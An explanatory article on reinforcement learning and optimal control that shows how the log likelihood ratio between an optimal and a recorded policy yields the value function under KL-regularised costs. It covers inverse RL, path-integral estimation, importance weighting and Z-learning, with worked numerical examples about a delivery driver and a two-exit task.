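# Recovering an optimal value function from recordings of non-optimal behaviour

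## What does it mean to recover a value function from recorded behaviour?

In optimal control and reinforcement learning, which study how an agent should act over many steps, a value function gives the total cost the agent can expect from each situation onward. Recovering an optimal value function from recorded behaviour means estimating those totals for an agent that acts as well as possible, using recordings of an agent that did not. The recordings may be a hospital's treatment histories, a robot's practice runs or a delivery driver's routes. Averaging the recorded outcomes gives the wrong answer because many of them followed from poor choices. The recordings are still useful because even an agent that acts poorly sometimes makes good choices.

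### States, actions and costs

In the delivery driver example, a *state* x is a junction where the driver has to choose a road, and an *action* a is the road chosen. The *transition probabilities* p(x′|x,a) give the chance of arriving next at each junction x′ after taking road a from x. Usually one junction is nearly certain, but roadworks may divert the van. A *trajectory* is the sequence of junctions and roads taken in one recorded trip. A *policy* π(a|x) is a rule that gives the probability of taking road a at junction x. The *cost* c(x,a) is the immediate penalty for taking road a from x, measured here in minutes. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

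In tasks with no natural end, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a cost 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A delivery trip ends at the customer's door, so γ can be 1. The states, actions, transition probabilities, costs and discount factor make up a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

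### Why the recorded average is the wrong number

Suppose the driver is at junction A. The ring road leads to the customer in 10 minutes. The high street leads to junction B in 4 minutes, and from there the driver can reach the customer in 3 more minutes by a bridge or 11 more by a detour. In the recordings, the driver ignores these travel times and takes each road half the time at both junctions. We call this recorded policy μ.

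The value of μ at a state is the expected total cost from that state when μ chooses every action:

V^μ(x) = E[ c(x₀,a₀) + γ c(x₁,a₁) + γ² c(x₂,a₂) + … | x₀ = x ]

Q^μ(x,a) is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow μ. From B the recorded driver needs 7 minutes on average, halfway between 3 and 11. The high street takes 4 + 7 = 11 minutes from A, against 10 by the ring road, and V^μ(A) is 10.5. A driver who always chose well would cross the bridge and reach the customer in 3 minutes from B and 7 from A. For that driver the ring road is three minutes slower than the high street, although the recorded averages make it look one minute faster.

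More recordings do not help with this. A million further trips by the same driver would pin down the 10.5 more precisely and leave it at 10.5. The two quantities obey different recursions, which Chen and colleagues treat as two separate operators. In terms of costs they read:

Q^μ(x,a) = c(x,a) + γ E[ average of Q^μ(x′,a′) over actions a′ chosen by μ ]

Q(x,a) = c(x,a) + γ E[ minimum of Q(x′,a′) over all actions a′ ]

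With the average in the upper line, the value of the present choice includes the effects of every later mistake. Using the minimum instead, as in the lower line, removes those effects, and V(x) is then the smallest Q(x,a) at x.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the value of the state, which is V(x) − Q(x,a) when lower is better. At A, the ring road has an advantage of half a minute under the recorded driver's values but −3 minutes under the optimal values, where the high street has an advantage of zero.

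### Comparing two policies

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an event under one policy divided by its probability under another. If a better driver takes the high street at junction A 91% of the time and the recorded driver takes it 50% of the time, the ratio for that choice is 1.82. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the first policy from the second is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the first policy's choices. At junction A, it is 0.91 × log 1.82 + 0.09 × log 0.18, or about 0.39.

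We can compute the ratio of two policies' probabilities for a whole trip as well as for a single choice. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action taken and the probability of the transition that follows. When we divide a trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under another, the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, because both drivers use the same streets. This leaves the product of the action ratios, which we can compute without a model of the traffic.

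The ratio is informative about value in control problems that penalise departures from a *reference policy* b. At every step, the agent incurs the ordinary cost plus a penalty equal to the *temperature* λ times the KL divergence of its policy from b. The *optimal policy* π* minimises the expected sum of costs and penalties, and the optimal value V includes the penalties. In these problems, log(π*(a|x)/b(a|x)) equals (V(x) − Q(x,a))/λ, where V(x) − Q(x,a) is the advantage.

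The reference policy is often the recorded one. If b is the driver's even split and λ is 1 minute, the totals are as follows.

| Minutes to the customer | Recorded driver | Best driver, no charge | Best driver, charge at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B | 7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| From A by the ring road | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| From A by the high street | 11 | 7 | 7.7 |
| From A | 10.5 | 7 | 8.3 |

When departing from habit is penalised, the optimal driver takes the high street 91% of the time, so this is the better driver with the ratio of 1.82. The logarithm of 1.82 is 0.6, which equals the gap between 8.3 and 7.7. As λ falls towards zero, the value at A falls towards 7. As λ grows, the value rises towards the recorded 10.5, because the penalty for departing from habit becomes too large to be worthwhile. "Optimal" here therefore always means optimal at a stated temperature and relative to a stated reference.

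### Forward and inverse problems

The calculations above took the minutes as known. Finding the best policy and its value from a known cost is the forward problem. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes this classical problem as finding the best control from the cost function, the dynamics and the initial conditions, and the inverse problem as finding the cost function from observed optimal behaviour and known dynamics. Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning.

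Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that has to merge onto a crowded freeway. Nobody has written down how drivers trade speed against safety on an entry ramp, but recordings of real merges exist, and the car's designers can look for the reward function that best explains them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives other examples, including an economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. In each case the data contain states, actions and next states but no rewards, which is why Kang calls the problem inverse.

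The question predates methods that learn from recordings. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance indices (in present terms, cost functions) would make a given control law optimal. For linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs, Kalman showed that a stable law is optimal exactly when its return difference, a measure of the strength of feedback, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit the machine-learning version of the question to Stuart Russell in 1998. Two years later, as Arora and Doshi recount, Andrew Ng and Russell observed that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes every policy optimal. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control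 with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, looked for the value function that made the observed transitions most likely and then computed the cost from it by an explicit formula. Earlier methods had guessed a cost, solved the forward problem to see what behaviour it implied, adjusted the guess and repeated. Dvijotham and Todorov could work directly from the value function because they studied KL-charged problems, in which the policy determines both the value function and the cost. Control designers had long done something similar when they picked a function that guarantees stability, treated it as an optimal value function and worked out which cost it would belong to.

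Dvijotham and Todorov's data came from the optimal controller, and Arora and Doshi describe a learner that assumes the agent it observes is acting optimally. A driver who takes each road equally often at every junction is far from optimal. If the reference policy also splits evenly, an analyst who assumed this driver was optimal would find that every advantage is zero and conclude that the driver does not care whether the trip takes 7 minutes or 15.

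### Learning without further trials

A second distinction, between online and offline learning, applies to both forward and inverse problems. In online, or interactive, learning, the learner tries an action, sees what follows and can later test actions it is unsure about. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of recordings. Levine and colleagues give medicine as an example where offline learning may be the only acceptable option, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients to see what happens.

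Offline learning consists largely of answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the recorded one has to act differently from it. This is difficult even when someone has labelled every recorded state with the correct action. Levine and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Stéphane Ross and others, consider a task of H steps and a learner that errs at a rate ε on states like those in the recordings. The best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the learner to states the recordings do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner can try out its policy and obtain correct labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant.

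### Three situations that look alike

"Learning from non-optimal behaviour" can refer to quite different problems, depending on what the analyst has besides the poor recordings.

Sometimes the analyst has the driver's trips and also knows the cost, which here is minutes. This is ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and it does not require anyone to have driven the best route from start to finish. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how pieces of different recordings can be joined. If one trip goes from A to B and then takes the detour, and another starts elsewhere, passes through B and crosses the bridge, the two together contain the fast route from A. Plain imitation would not find that route. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state, assumes that the recordings come from an expert, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points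 out. The recordings here contain no optimal driver, so computing the ratio between optimal and recorded behaviour also requires the cost. In Dvijotham and Todorov's setting, where the reference is the system's uncontrolled behaviour and λ is 1, the probability of a trajectory under optimal control is its uncontrolled probability multiplied by the exponential of minus its total cost, up to a normalising factor. For the driver, the same rule makes the ratio for the 7-minute trip about 20 times that for the 10-minute trip.

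In other cases the cost is unknown but a sample of optimal behaviour is available. Suppose the depot has records of both the ordinary driver and an excellent one, but nobody knows what the excellent one is trying to achieve. The likelihood ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to guess which driver made a given choice. The classifier's odds, corrected for the sizes of the samples, approximate the ratio. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) builds an inverse method on such a classifier, which separates an expert's transitions from a learner's. If the ordinary driver's policy is the reference policy and the excellent driver is optimal in the charged sense, the logarithm of the ratio gives every action's advantage in units of λ, without a cost function being supplied. These advantages don't determine a unique cost and value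 function, since different pairs can produce the same ratio. Dvijotham and Todorov addressed the same kind of problem, but they had a formula for the reference behaviour instead of recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies a related set-up that adds several weaker agents to an optimal one and requires a known upper limit on how far each falls short. These limits rule out rewards under which a weaker agent would fall short by more than its limit.

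The hardest case is poor recordings with neither a cost nor an optimal sample. The analyst can estimate the recorded policy, which is one side of the ratio, but has no data for estimating the other. The even split at the bridge fits both a driver who wants to arrive quickly and is bad at it and a driver who enjoys both roads equally. More trips from the same driver would not distinguish these explanations, so the analyst needs information from outside the recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a stated bound on each demonstrator's shortfall and recovers the whole set of rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound. Setting the bound to zero assumes again that the driver is optimal, while loosening it admits more rewards to the set.

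## Why does the ratio between the optimal and the recorded policy contain the value function?

An agent that is penalized for every departure from a reference policy departs only as far as the reduction in later costs justifies, so the size of the departure measures that reduction. The measurement is exact when the penalty is a KL divergence, because a KL divergence is an average of the log likelihood ratio. Below, the recorded policy is the reference policy b.

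### From the charge to the identity

At each state x the agent chooses a policy π(·|x), incurs the cost c(x,a) of the action it takes, and pays λ KL(π‖b). Let Q(x,a) = c(x,a) + γ E[V(x′)] be the cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, with all later charges included. The optimal value is then

V(x) = min over π of Σ_a π(a|x) [ Q(x,a) + λ log( π(a|x) / b(a|x) ) ]

Since Q equals −λ log exp(−Q/λ), both terms in the bracket fit under one logarithm:

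V(x) = min over π of λ Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / [ b(a|x) exp(−Q(x,a)/λ) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence. The one defect is that the quantities b(a|x) exp(−Q(x,a)/λ) don't sum to 1 over the actions. Call their sum N(x):

N(x) = Σ_a b(a|x) exp(−Q(x,a)/λ)

Dividing each of them by N(x) gives a proper probability distribution, and the logarithm of N(x) comes out as a separate term:

V(x) = −λ log N(x) + min over π of λ KL( π ‖ b exp(−Q/λ) / N )

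Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. So the optimal policy is b exp(−Q/λ)/N, and the remaining cost is V(x) = −λ log N(x).

This is why the normaliser is the value. N(x) came in only to make the probabilities sum to 1, but once the agent has chosen the best policy, −λ log N(x) is all that is left of the minimised cost. Replacing N(x) by exp(−V(x)/λ) gives

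π*(a|x) = b(a|x) exp( (V(x) − Q(x,a)) / λ )

λ log( π*(a|x) / b(a|x) ) = V(x) − Q(x,a)

The right-hand side of the last line is the advantage of action a. The steps follow Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, and keep the temperature explicit, as Piray and Daw (2021) do in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*. The idea is older than both papers, and *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) describes the variational foundations of such identities as classical.

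The charged value V is −λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(−Q/λ) under b. Low costs dominate that average, so V is a soft minimum of Q, never below the smallest Q and never above the average of Q under b.

Every policy has its own charged values, but the advantages of a half-improved policy can't be read off from its log ratio to b. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the log ratio matches a policy's own advantages in every state and for every action, the policy is optimal. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, such a match forces the policy's value to equal −λ log Σ b exp(−Q/λ). This is the optimality equation, which has a single solution when γ is below 1. The delivery driver's policy, for instance, has a log ratio to itself of zero everywhere, although its own advantages at junction A are not zero.

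The derivation also holds when transitions are unpredictable, because Q already averages over the next states. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents, whose users and tools respond unpredictably. It also shows that the immediate cost is harder to recover than the advantage. Rearranging the identity gives c(x,a) = V(x) − γ E[V(x′)] − λ log(π*/b), so recovering the cost from the ratio also requires the two value terms.

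### Transitions and whole trajectories

Some recordings contain states but no actions. Motion capture, for example, shows where a body went and not which commands went to the muscles. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of problems that suits such data. The agent chooses the probability π(y|x) of each next state y directly. It pays a state cost q(x) plus the KL divergence of π from the passive dynamics p(y|x), which are the transitions that occur without control. If the reference is a recorded policy, the passive dynamics are the transition probabilities averaged over the recorded actions:

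p(y|x) = Σ_a p(y|x,a) b(a|x)

With λ = 1 the derivation runs as before, with V(y) in the place of Q. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−V(x)) the *desirability* of a state, since it is large where the cost-to-go is small. In terms of z the results are

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_y p(y|x) z(y)

π*(y|x) = p(y|x) z(y) / Σ_y′ p(y′|x) z(y′)

log( π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ) = V(x) − q(x) − V(y)

The first line is a Bellman equation without a minimum. It is linear in the unknowns z, which is why the problems are called "linearly solvable". Given the costs of the terminal states, solving one set of simultaneous linear equations gives every value. Todorov says this takes as much work as half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

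For a whole trajectory τ = (x₀, x₁, …, x_T) that ends in a terminal state, the log ratios add up. The value of x₁ enters with a minus sign at the first step and a plus sign at the second, so it cancels, and the same happens at every intermediate state. At the terminal state the value is just the state cost. What remains is

p*(τ) / p(τ) = exp( −Σ_t q(x_t) ) / z(x₀)

The ratios for two trajectories from the same start therefore differ only through the trajectories' total costs. The value of the start gives the normaliser, z(x₀). Because the probabilities p*(τ) sum to 1, z(x₀) must be the average of exp(−Σq) over passive trajectories, so V can be estimated from recordings when the cost is known. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* presents a theorem that choosing the best policy, the best transition distribution and the best trajectory distribution are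 equivalent problems.

The cancellation can be incomplete when the ratio compares actions. The action form contains the *expected* value of the next state, but the next step starts from the value of the state that actually occurred. Oh and colleagues point out that the two agree only if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, each step leaves a term for the difference between them, which is due to good or bad luck. The transition form doesn't have this problem because it compares the probabilities of the state that was reached.

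Discounting changes one term. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, derives the identity for rewards and an inverse temperature β. Converted to costs, with λ = 1/β, it reads

λ log( π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ) = V(x) − q(x) − γ V(y)

With a discount, the equation for the desirability contains z(y) raised to the power γ. Uchibe notes that this makes the equation nonlinear, although Todorov observed that simple iteration still converged rapidly. The short trajectory formula no longer holds either, because each intermediate state now adds V once and subtracts only γV, leaving (1 − γ)V in the sum.

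### An example with two exits

Suppose that, in the recorded behaviour, a start state S leads to exit L or exit R with probability ½ each. The state costs are 1 for S, 0 for L and 2 for R, and λ is 1.

The exits are terminal, so V(L) = 0 and V(R) = 2. Their desirabilities are 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, which average 0.568. Multiplying this average by exp(−1) for the cost of S gives z(S) = 0.209, so V(S) = −log 0.209 = 1.566. The optimal probability of L is ½ × 1/0.568 = 0.881.

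| | Exit L | Exit R |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Optimal probability | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.566 | −1.434 |
| V(S) − q(S) − V(exit) | 1.566 − 1 − 0 = 0.566 | 1.566 − 1 − 2 = −1.434 |

The last two rows agree, as the identity requires. The two log ratios differ by exactly 2, which is the difference in value between the exits. The trajectory form gives the same answer, since exp(−1)/0.209 and 0.881/0.5 are both 1.762.

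Todorov interprets the log ratio as a price. Before each transition the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. A negative price is money received. In the example the controller pays 0.566 if the transition leads to L and receives 1.434 if it leads to R. The total cost, including the price, is 1 + 0.566 + 0 = 1.566 through L and 1 − 1.434 + 2 = 1.566 through R. At the optimum this total equals V(S) whichever exit follows, because otherwise the controller could do better by shifting probability towards the exit with the lower total. The expected price, 0.881 × 0.566 − 0.119 × 1.434 = 0.328, is the KL divergence.

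For any temperature, the value of the start is

V(S) = 1 − λ log( ½ + ½ exp(−2/λ) )

| λ | V(S) | Probability of L | Expected cost without the charge | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 0.05 |

As λ falls towards 0, exp(−2/λ) vanishes and V(S) approaches 1 + λ log 2, which tends to 1. This is the ordinary optimal cost, 1 for the start and 0 for the zero-cost exit. As λ grows, exp(−2/λ) approaches 1 − 2/λ, the logarithm approaches −1/λ, and V(S) tends to 2. This is the recorded policy's expected cost, 1 for the start and an average of 1 for the exits. Piray and Daw describe the same two limits for the whole class of problems. The charge is small at the top of the table because λ is small, and at the bottom because the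 agent hardly departs from the recorded policy.

Multiplying all the costs and λ by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In Todorov's example, a fair coin costs 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and λ is 1. The optimal controller biases the coin to land heads 27% of the time. R has the same probability in the row for λ = 2, where the exits differ in cost by 2. An analyst who knows only the ratio therefore needs another source for λ to convert the advantages into minutes or money.

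### What the identity assumes

The logarithm of the ratio between π and b is a difference of values because the agent is penalised by the KL divergence between them. If the penalty were their squared difference, the difference between the two probabilities would fall linearly as Q rose, and this would no longer hold. Todorov defends the KL divergence as a sensible measure of control effort because in continuous systems it reduces to the quadratic energy penalty that engineers already use. That is a fair defence for a robot arm, but for a driver or a physician the KL penalty is an assumption about what makes it hard to depart from habit, and computing the ratio does not test it.

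The optimal policy is also limited to actions that b takes. If b(a|x) is zero, so is π*(a|x), because placing any probability on that action would incur an infinite penalty. Had the delivery driver never taken the bridge, the value at junction B would have been 11 minutes at every temperature. Todorov regards this restriction as useful in physical systems because it stops the agent from jumping straight to the goal. The restriction also means that a V recovered from recordings is the lowest cost achievable with actions the recorded agent takes at least occasionally.

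The transition form makes a stronger assumption, that the agent can produce any distribution over next states that the passive dynamics permit. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, argue that this is too restrictive in practice. Even in a linear system with Gaussian noise, a controller can shift the mean of the next state but can't change its variance. They show that, in systems where the noise enters together with the control, the freedom to choose any permitted distribution would amount to letting the controller see each disturbance before acting. They instead compare the controlled system with a new reference, the same system driven by random inputs in place of control, and recover a linear equation for the desirability without this assumption.

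Piray and Daw face this difficulty in problems with discrete states. They first derive their equations for deterministic moves, where choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state. When outcomes are random, they compute the ideal transition distribution and then look for the policy that comes closest to producing it. This works on a two-step task that psychologists use to study planning, but they also construct tasks on which it fails. The action form of the identity avoids the difficulty, provided that the recordings include the actions.

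In continuous time, *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (Kappen and Ruiz, 2015) obtains the optimal cost-to-go as minus the logarithm of an average of exponentiated costs, as in the discrete case. With several control inputs, the result also requires the product of the control-cost matrix and the noise covariance to equal λ times the identity matrix. The control cost must therefore be high in directions where the noise is small. Todorov lists this coupling among the limits of the approach and suggests that raising the state costs can partly compensate for it.

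### The ordinary optimum

The simplest objection is that the penalty for departing from the recorded policy isn't part of the original problem. A dispatcher wants the fastest route, not the one that best balances speed against resemblance to an ordinary driver's habits. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices among a few actions with unknown rewards, makes a related point about learning. An algorithm may very quickly come close to the best performance with the penalty included and still not be the best when the penalty is left out.

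The charged value can also rank states differently from the ordinary optimum. In the example, V(S) is 1.566 when R costs 2 but would be 1 if both exits cost 0, although the ordinary optimum is 1 in both cases. Todorov presents this as a preference for error tolerance, because a state from which several routes succeed gets a lower cost-to-go than one that requires a precise choice. Whether that is an advantage depends on the task. The value also depends on whose behaviour was the reference. If the recorded agent had taken L nine times in ten, V(S) would have been 1.09 instead of 1.566.

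Dvijotham and Todorov anticipated the complaint that methods built on this formulation do not solve the problem people want to solve. They reply first that the formulation is newer than the traditional MDP but no less natural, since physical systems have continuous actions and move even when nobody controls them. This seems right for walking or flying, but it is a weak argument for problems with discrete choices.

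Their second reply is that an ordinary MDP can often be embedded in a linearly solvable one. For each state, the method looks for a state cost q(x) and passive dynamics p(·|x) such that every ordinary action costs the same in both problems:

q(x) + KL( p(·|x,a) ‖ p(·|x) ) = c(x,a) for every action a

These equations are linear in q(x) and in the logarithms of the passive probabilities, so they are easy to solve. An exact solution generally requires a state to have no more actions than possible next states. Unlike the original agent, the embedded agent can also choose distributions that lie between the ordinary actions, so their optimal values may differ.

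In published tests, the approximations came close. Todorov modelled a machine with 100 levels of condition that deteriorates over 50 time steps unless the owner pays for repairs. The approximate values correlated almost perfectly with the exact ones (R² = 0.993), and the resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. Dvijotham and Todorov tested the inverse problem by giving their method the exact visit frequencies of an ordinary optimal agent in a grid world. The inferred policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid reported and 0.3% above it on the largest. Neither paper gives an error bound for the embedding, so these results are encouraging but don't guarantee much about a new problem.

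Using a small λ is a more direct answer, and its effect on V is easy to bound. The charged agent can still follow the ordinary optimal policy, so V can't exceed that policy's ordinary cost plus its charges. If b splits evenly between two roads, always choosing one of them incurs a charge of λ log 2, or about 0.69λ, at each junction. The delivery driver passes two junctions on the fastest route, so at λ = 1 minute V(A) is at most 7 + 1.39 = 8.39 minutes, and its actual value is 8.29. The bound is useful only when b gives the best actions a reasonable probability. It also fails for continuous actions, because a policy with no randomness then incurs an infinite charge, as Ito and Kashima point out.

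Todorov uses the same reasoning to find shortest paths. The charge at each step has an upper limit, so raising the cost of every step eventually makes the charge negligible by comparison. Todorov later tested this on a map of 190,914 internet routers with a cost of 40 per step. Dividing the values by 40 and rounding down gave every shortest path length correctly, about five times faster than dynamic programming. The cost per step can't rise without limit, because exp(−V) eventually becomes too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. Piray and Daw, who propose the model as an account of planning in the brain, expect neurons to face a similar limit on precision.

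Of the two remedies, only the small λ keeps the recorded policy as the reference. The embedding constructs passive dynamics that make the costs match, and these usually differ from the recorded behaviour. It can help solve an ordinary problem quickly, but the denominator of its ratio is no longer the recorded policy.

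## If the cost is known, how do poor trajectories yield the optimal value?

A driver who picks roads at random sometimes takes the fastest route. An analyst who knows the cost of each recorded trip can give more weight to lower-cost trips, and the identity between log ratios and values determines the weights. The analyst can then get the optimal value from the weighted recordings without searching for the optimal policy.

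### An average over whole trajectories

Suppose for now that the recorded policy is the reference b, that each action leads to one definite next state x′, that there is no discount and that every trajectory ends in a terminal state. The optimal value is the soft minimum of the action costs, so

exp(−V(x)/λ) = Σ_a b(a|x) exp(−c(x,a)/λ) exp(−V(x′)/λ)

The last factor is the left-hand side one step later. As Todorov does for transitions, we can therefore substitute the equation into itself until every trajectory has ended. Each substitution multiplies in one more probability under b and adds one more cost to the exponent. What remains is an average over trajectories τ, each with its total cost C(τ):

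V(x) = −λ log E_b[ exp(−C(τ)/λ) ]

This is the path-integral formula. It turns into an estimator as follows.

1. Collect the recorded trajectories that start at x, along with the remainders of those that pass through it.
2. Add up the cost of each one.
3. Divide each total by −λ and exponentiate.
4. Average the results.
5. Take the logarithm of the average and multiply by −λ.

A computer rounds exp(−1000) to zero, so in practice it helps to subtract the smallest total from every total before step 3 and add it back at the end.

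Here are eight trips from junction A by the delivery driver who splits evenly at every junction, with λ at 1 minute.

| Route from A | Trips | Minutes | exp(−minutes) | Normalised weight of each trip | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 4 | 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.18 | 9% |
| High street and bridge | 2 | 7 | 0.0009119 | 3.64 | 91% |
| High street and detour | 2 | 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

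The recorded trips average 10.5 minutes. The exponentiated costs average 0.000251, and the negative logarithm of that average is 8.29, which is the optimal charged value at A.

Dividing each exponentiated cost by their average gives the normalised weights. These are the likelihood ratios p*(τ)/p_b(τ) of trajectories under optimal and recorded behaviour, so the optimal driver takes the bridge 3.64 times as often as the recorded driver. The weights can also be used to calculate other properties of optimal behaviour. For example, the weighted average trip time is 7.27 minutes, so the remaining 1.02 of the 8.29 is the penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour.

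*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same formula for language models, with rewards in place of costs. The trajectories are completions sampled from a reference model. The assumption that each action leads to one definite next state holds because adding a word to a text has only one possible result.

### Recordings from another policy

If the recordings come from a policy μ that is not the reference, the cheap trajectories appear in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each exponentiated cost by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

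V(x) = −λ log E_μ[ exp(−C(τ)/λ) × Π_t b(a_t|x_t)/μ(a_t|x_t) ]

The probability of a trajectory under μ contains a factor μ(a|x) for every action, and multiplying by the product replaces each of these factors with b(a|x). The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. The analyst must know μ or estimate it from how often the agent took each action.

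In the example with two exits, the start costs 1, exit L costs 0 and exit R costs 2, and each exit has probability one half under the reference. Suppose the recorded agent took L only 20% of the time, so ten recordings contain two exits by L and eight by R.

| | Exit L | Exit R |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 2 | 8 |
| Total cost | 1 | 3 |
| exp(−cost) | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| b/μ | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.920 | 0.031 |

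The average product is (2 × 0.920 + 8 × 0.031)/10 = 0.209, and its negative logarithm is 1.566, as before. Without the correction, the estimate would be 2.18.

If the recorded agent had taken L with the optimal probability of 0.881, the product would be 0.209 for both exits, and a single recording would give the exact answer. Kappen and Ruiz prove more generally, for continuous time, that every trajectory under the optimal control yields the same number, the optimal cost-to-go. Recordings of poor behaviour can also give the right value, but it takes many more of them.

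### The same correction in continuous time

A robot arm moves continuously, so the analyst has no separate actions whose ratios could be multiplied. In the problems that Kappen and Ruiz study, the system moves during a short interval dt because of its natural drift, a push u dt from the controller, and a random disturbance dW with variance dt. The reference is the same system with u = 0.

The controller and the noise together produced a displacement of u dt + dW. Without the controller, the noise would have had to produce all of it. Both possibilities have Gaussian probabilities with the same variance, and their ratio is

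exp( −(u dt + dW)²/(2dt) + dW²/(2dt) ) = exp( −½u² dt − u dW )

The product of these ratios over all the intervals is the weight of the whole path. By Girsanov's theorem, it converges to exp(−½∫u² dt − ∫u dW) as the intervals shrink. The first term in the exponent lowers the weight whenever the controller pushed. The second raises it if the noise opposed the push, because the path then looks more like one that an uncontrolled system would follow.

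Unlike the product of action ratios, this weight usually requires a model. To find dW from recorded positions, the analyst must know the drift and the push and subtract both. With the random-input reference of Ito and Kashima, however, the path-integral formula needs only the recorded paths and their costs. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) derives a discrete-time ratio that also allows the recorded system to be noisier than the reference.

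### Learning one state at a time

Averaging whole trajectories ignores the fact that many of them pass through the same states. Todorov introduced Z-learning to make use of this. The method keeps an estimate of the desirability z(x) = exp(−V(x)) of every state, here with λ = 1. For each recorded step from x to x′ with state cost q, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards a new target:

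z(x) ← (1 − η) z(x) + η exp(−q) z(x′)

In the two-exit example, the target for the start is 0.368 after a step to L and 0.050 after a step to R. If the two steps occur equally often and η shrinks over time, the estimate converges to 0.209. If the analyst replays a fixed set of recordings many times, the estimates converge to the solution of the linear Bellman equation with the observed transition frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

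Most methods that learn from single steps find the value of the policy that produced those steps. Z-learning finds the optimal value even though its steps come from the passive dynamics. Q-learning, the standard alternative, also finds the optimal value, but it stores a value for every action in every state and takes a minimum over actions at each update. Todorov ran both methods on grid worlds with the same random policy. They did equally well on a small grid, and Z-learning was faster on a larger one.

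When the steps come from behaviour other than the passive dynamics, the term exp(−q) z(x′) must be multiplied by p(x′|x)/μ(x′|x), the ratio of the passive to the recorded transition probability. Todorov points out that this requires a model of the passive dynamics. If the recordings include actions, the ratio of action probabilities b(a|x)/μ(a|x) can be used instead, and no model is needed.

### When chance decides the outcome

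So far every difference between trajectories has come from the agent's choices. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether a trip costs 0 or 2 and that the agent has no say. The expected cost is 1, and there is no charge because there is nothing to choose, so V is 1. With λ = 1 the path-integral formula gives

−log( ½ + ½ exp(−2) ) = 0.566

This is the same calculation as for the two exits, apart from the cost of the start. It gave the right answer for the two exits because the agent could favour the cheaper one. A list of total costs looks the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know who or what decided the outcome.

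Jensen's inequality proves that the error always has this sign. The average of a convex function of a random quantity is at least the function of its average. Since exp(−C/λ) is convex in C,

E[ exp(−C/λ) ] ≥ exp( −E[C]/λ )

Taking logarithms preserves the inequality and multiplying by −λ reverses it:

−λ log E[ exp(−C/λ) ] ≤ E[C]

The two sides are equal only if C is the same for every outcome. In a problem with both choices and chance, the inequality applies at each chance event, so the path-integral formula gives a lower bound on V. When the costs vary little compared with λ, the gap for a single chance event is about the variance of the cost divided by 2λ. For the coin, the formula gives 0.95 at λ = 10 and 0.07 at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ increases this error, although it otherwise brings the charged value closer to the ordinary optimum.

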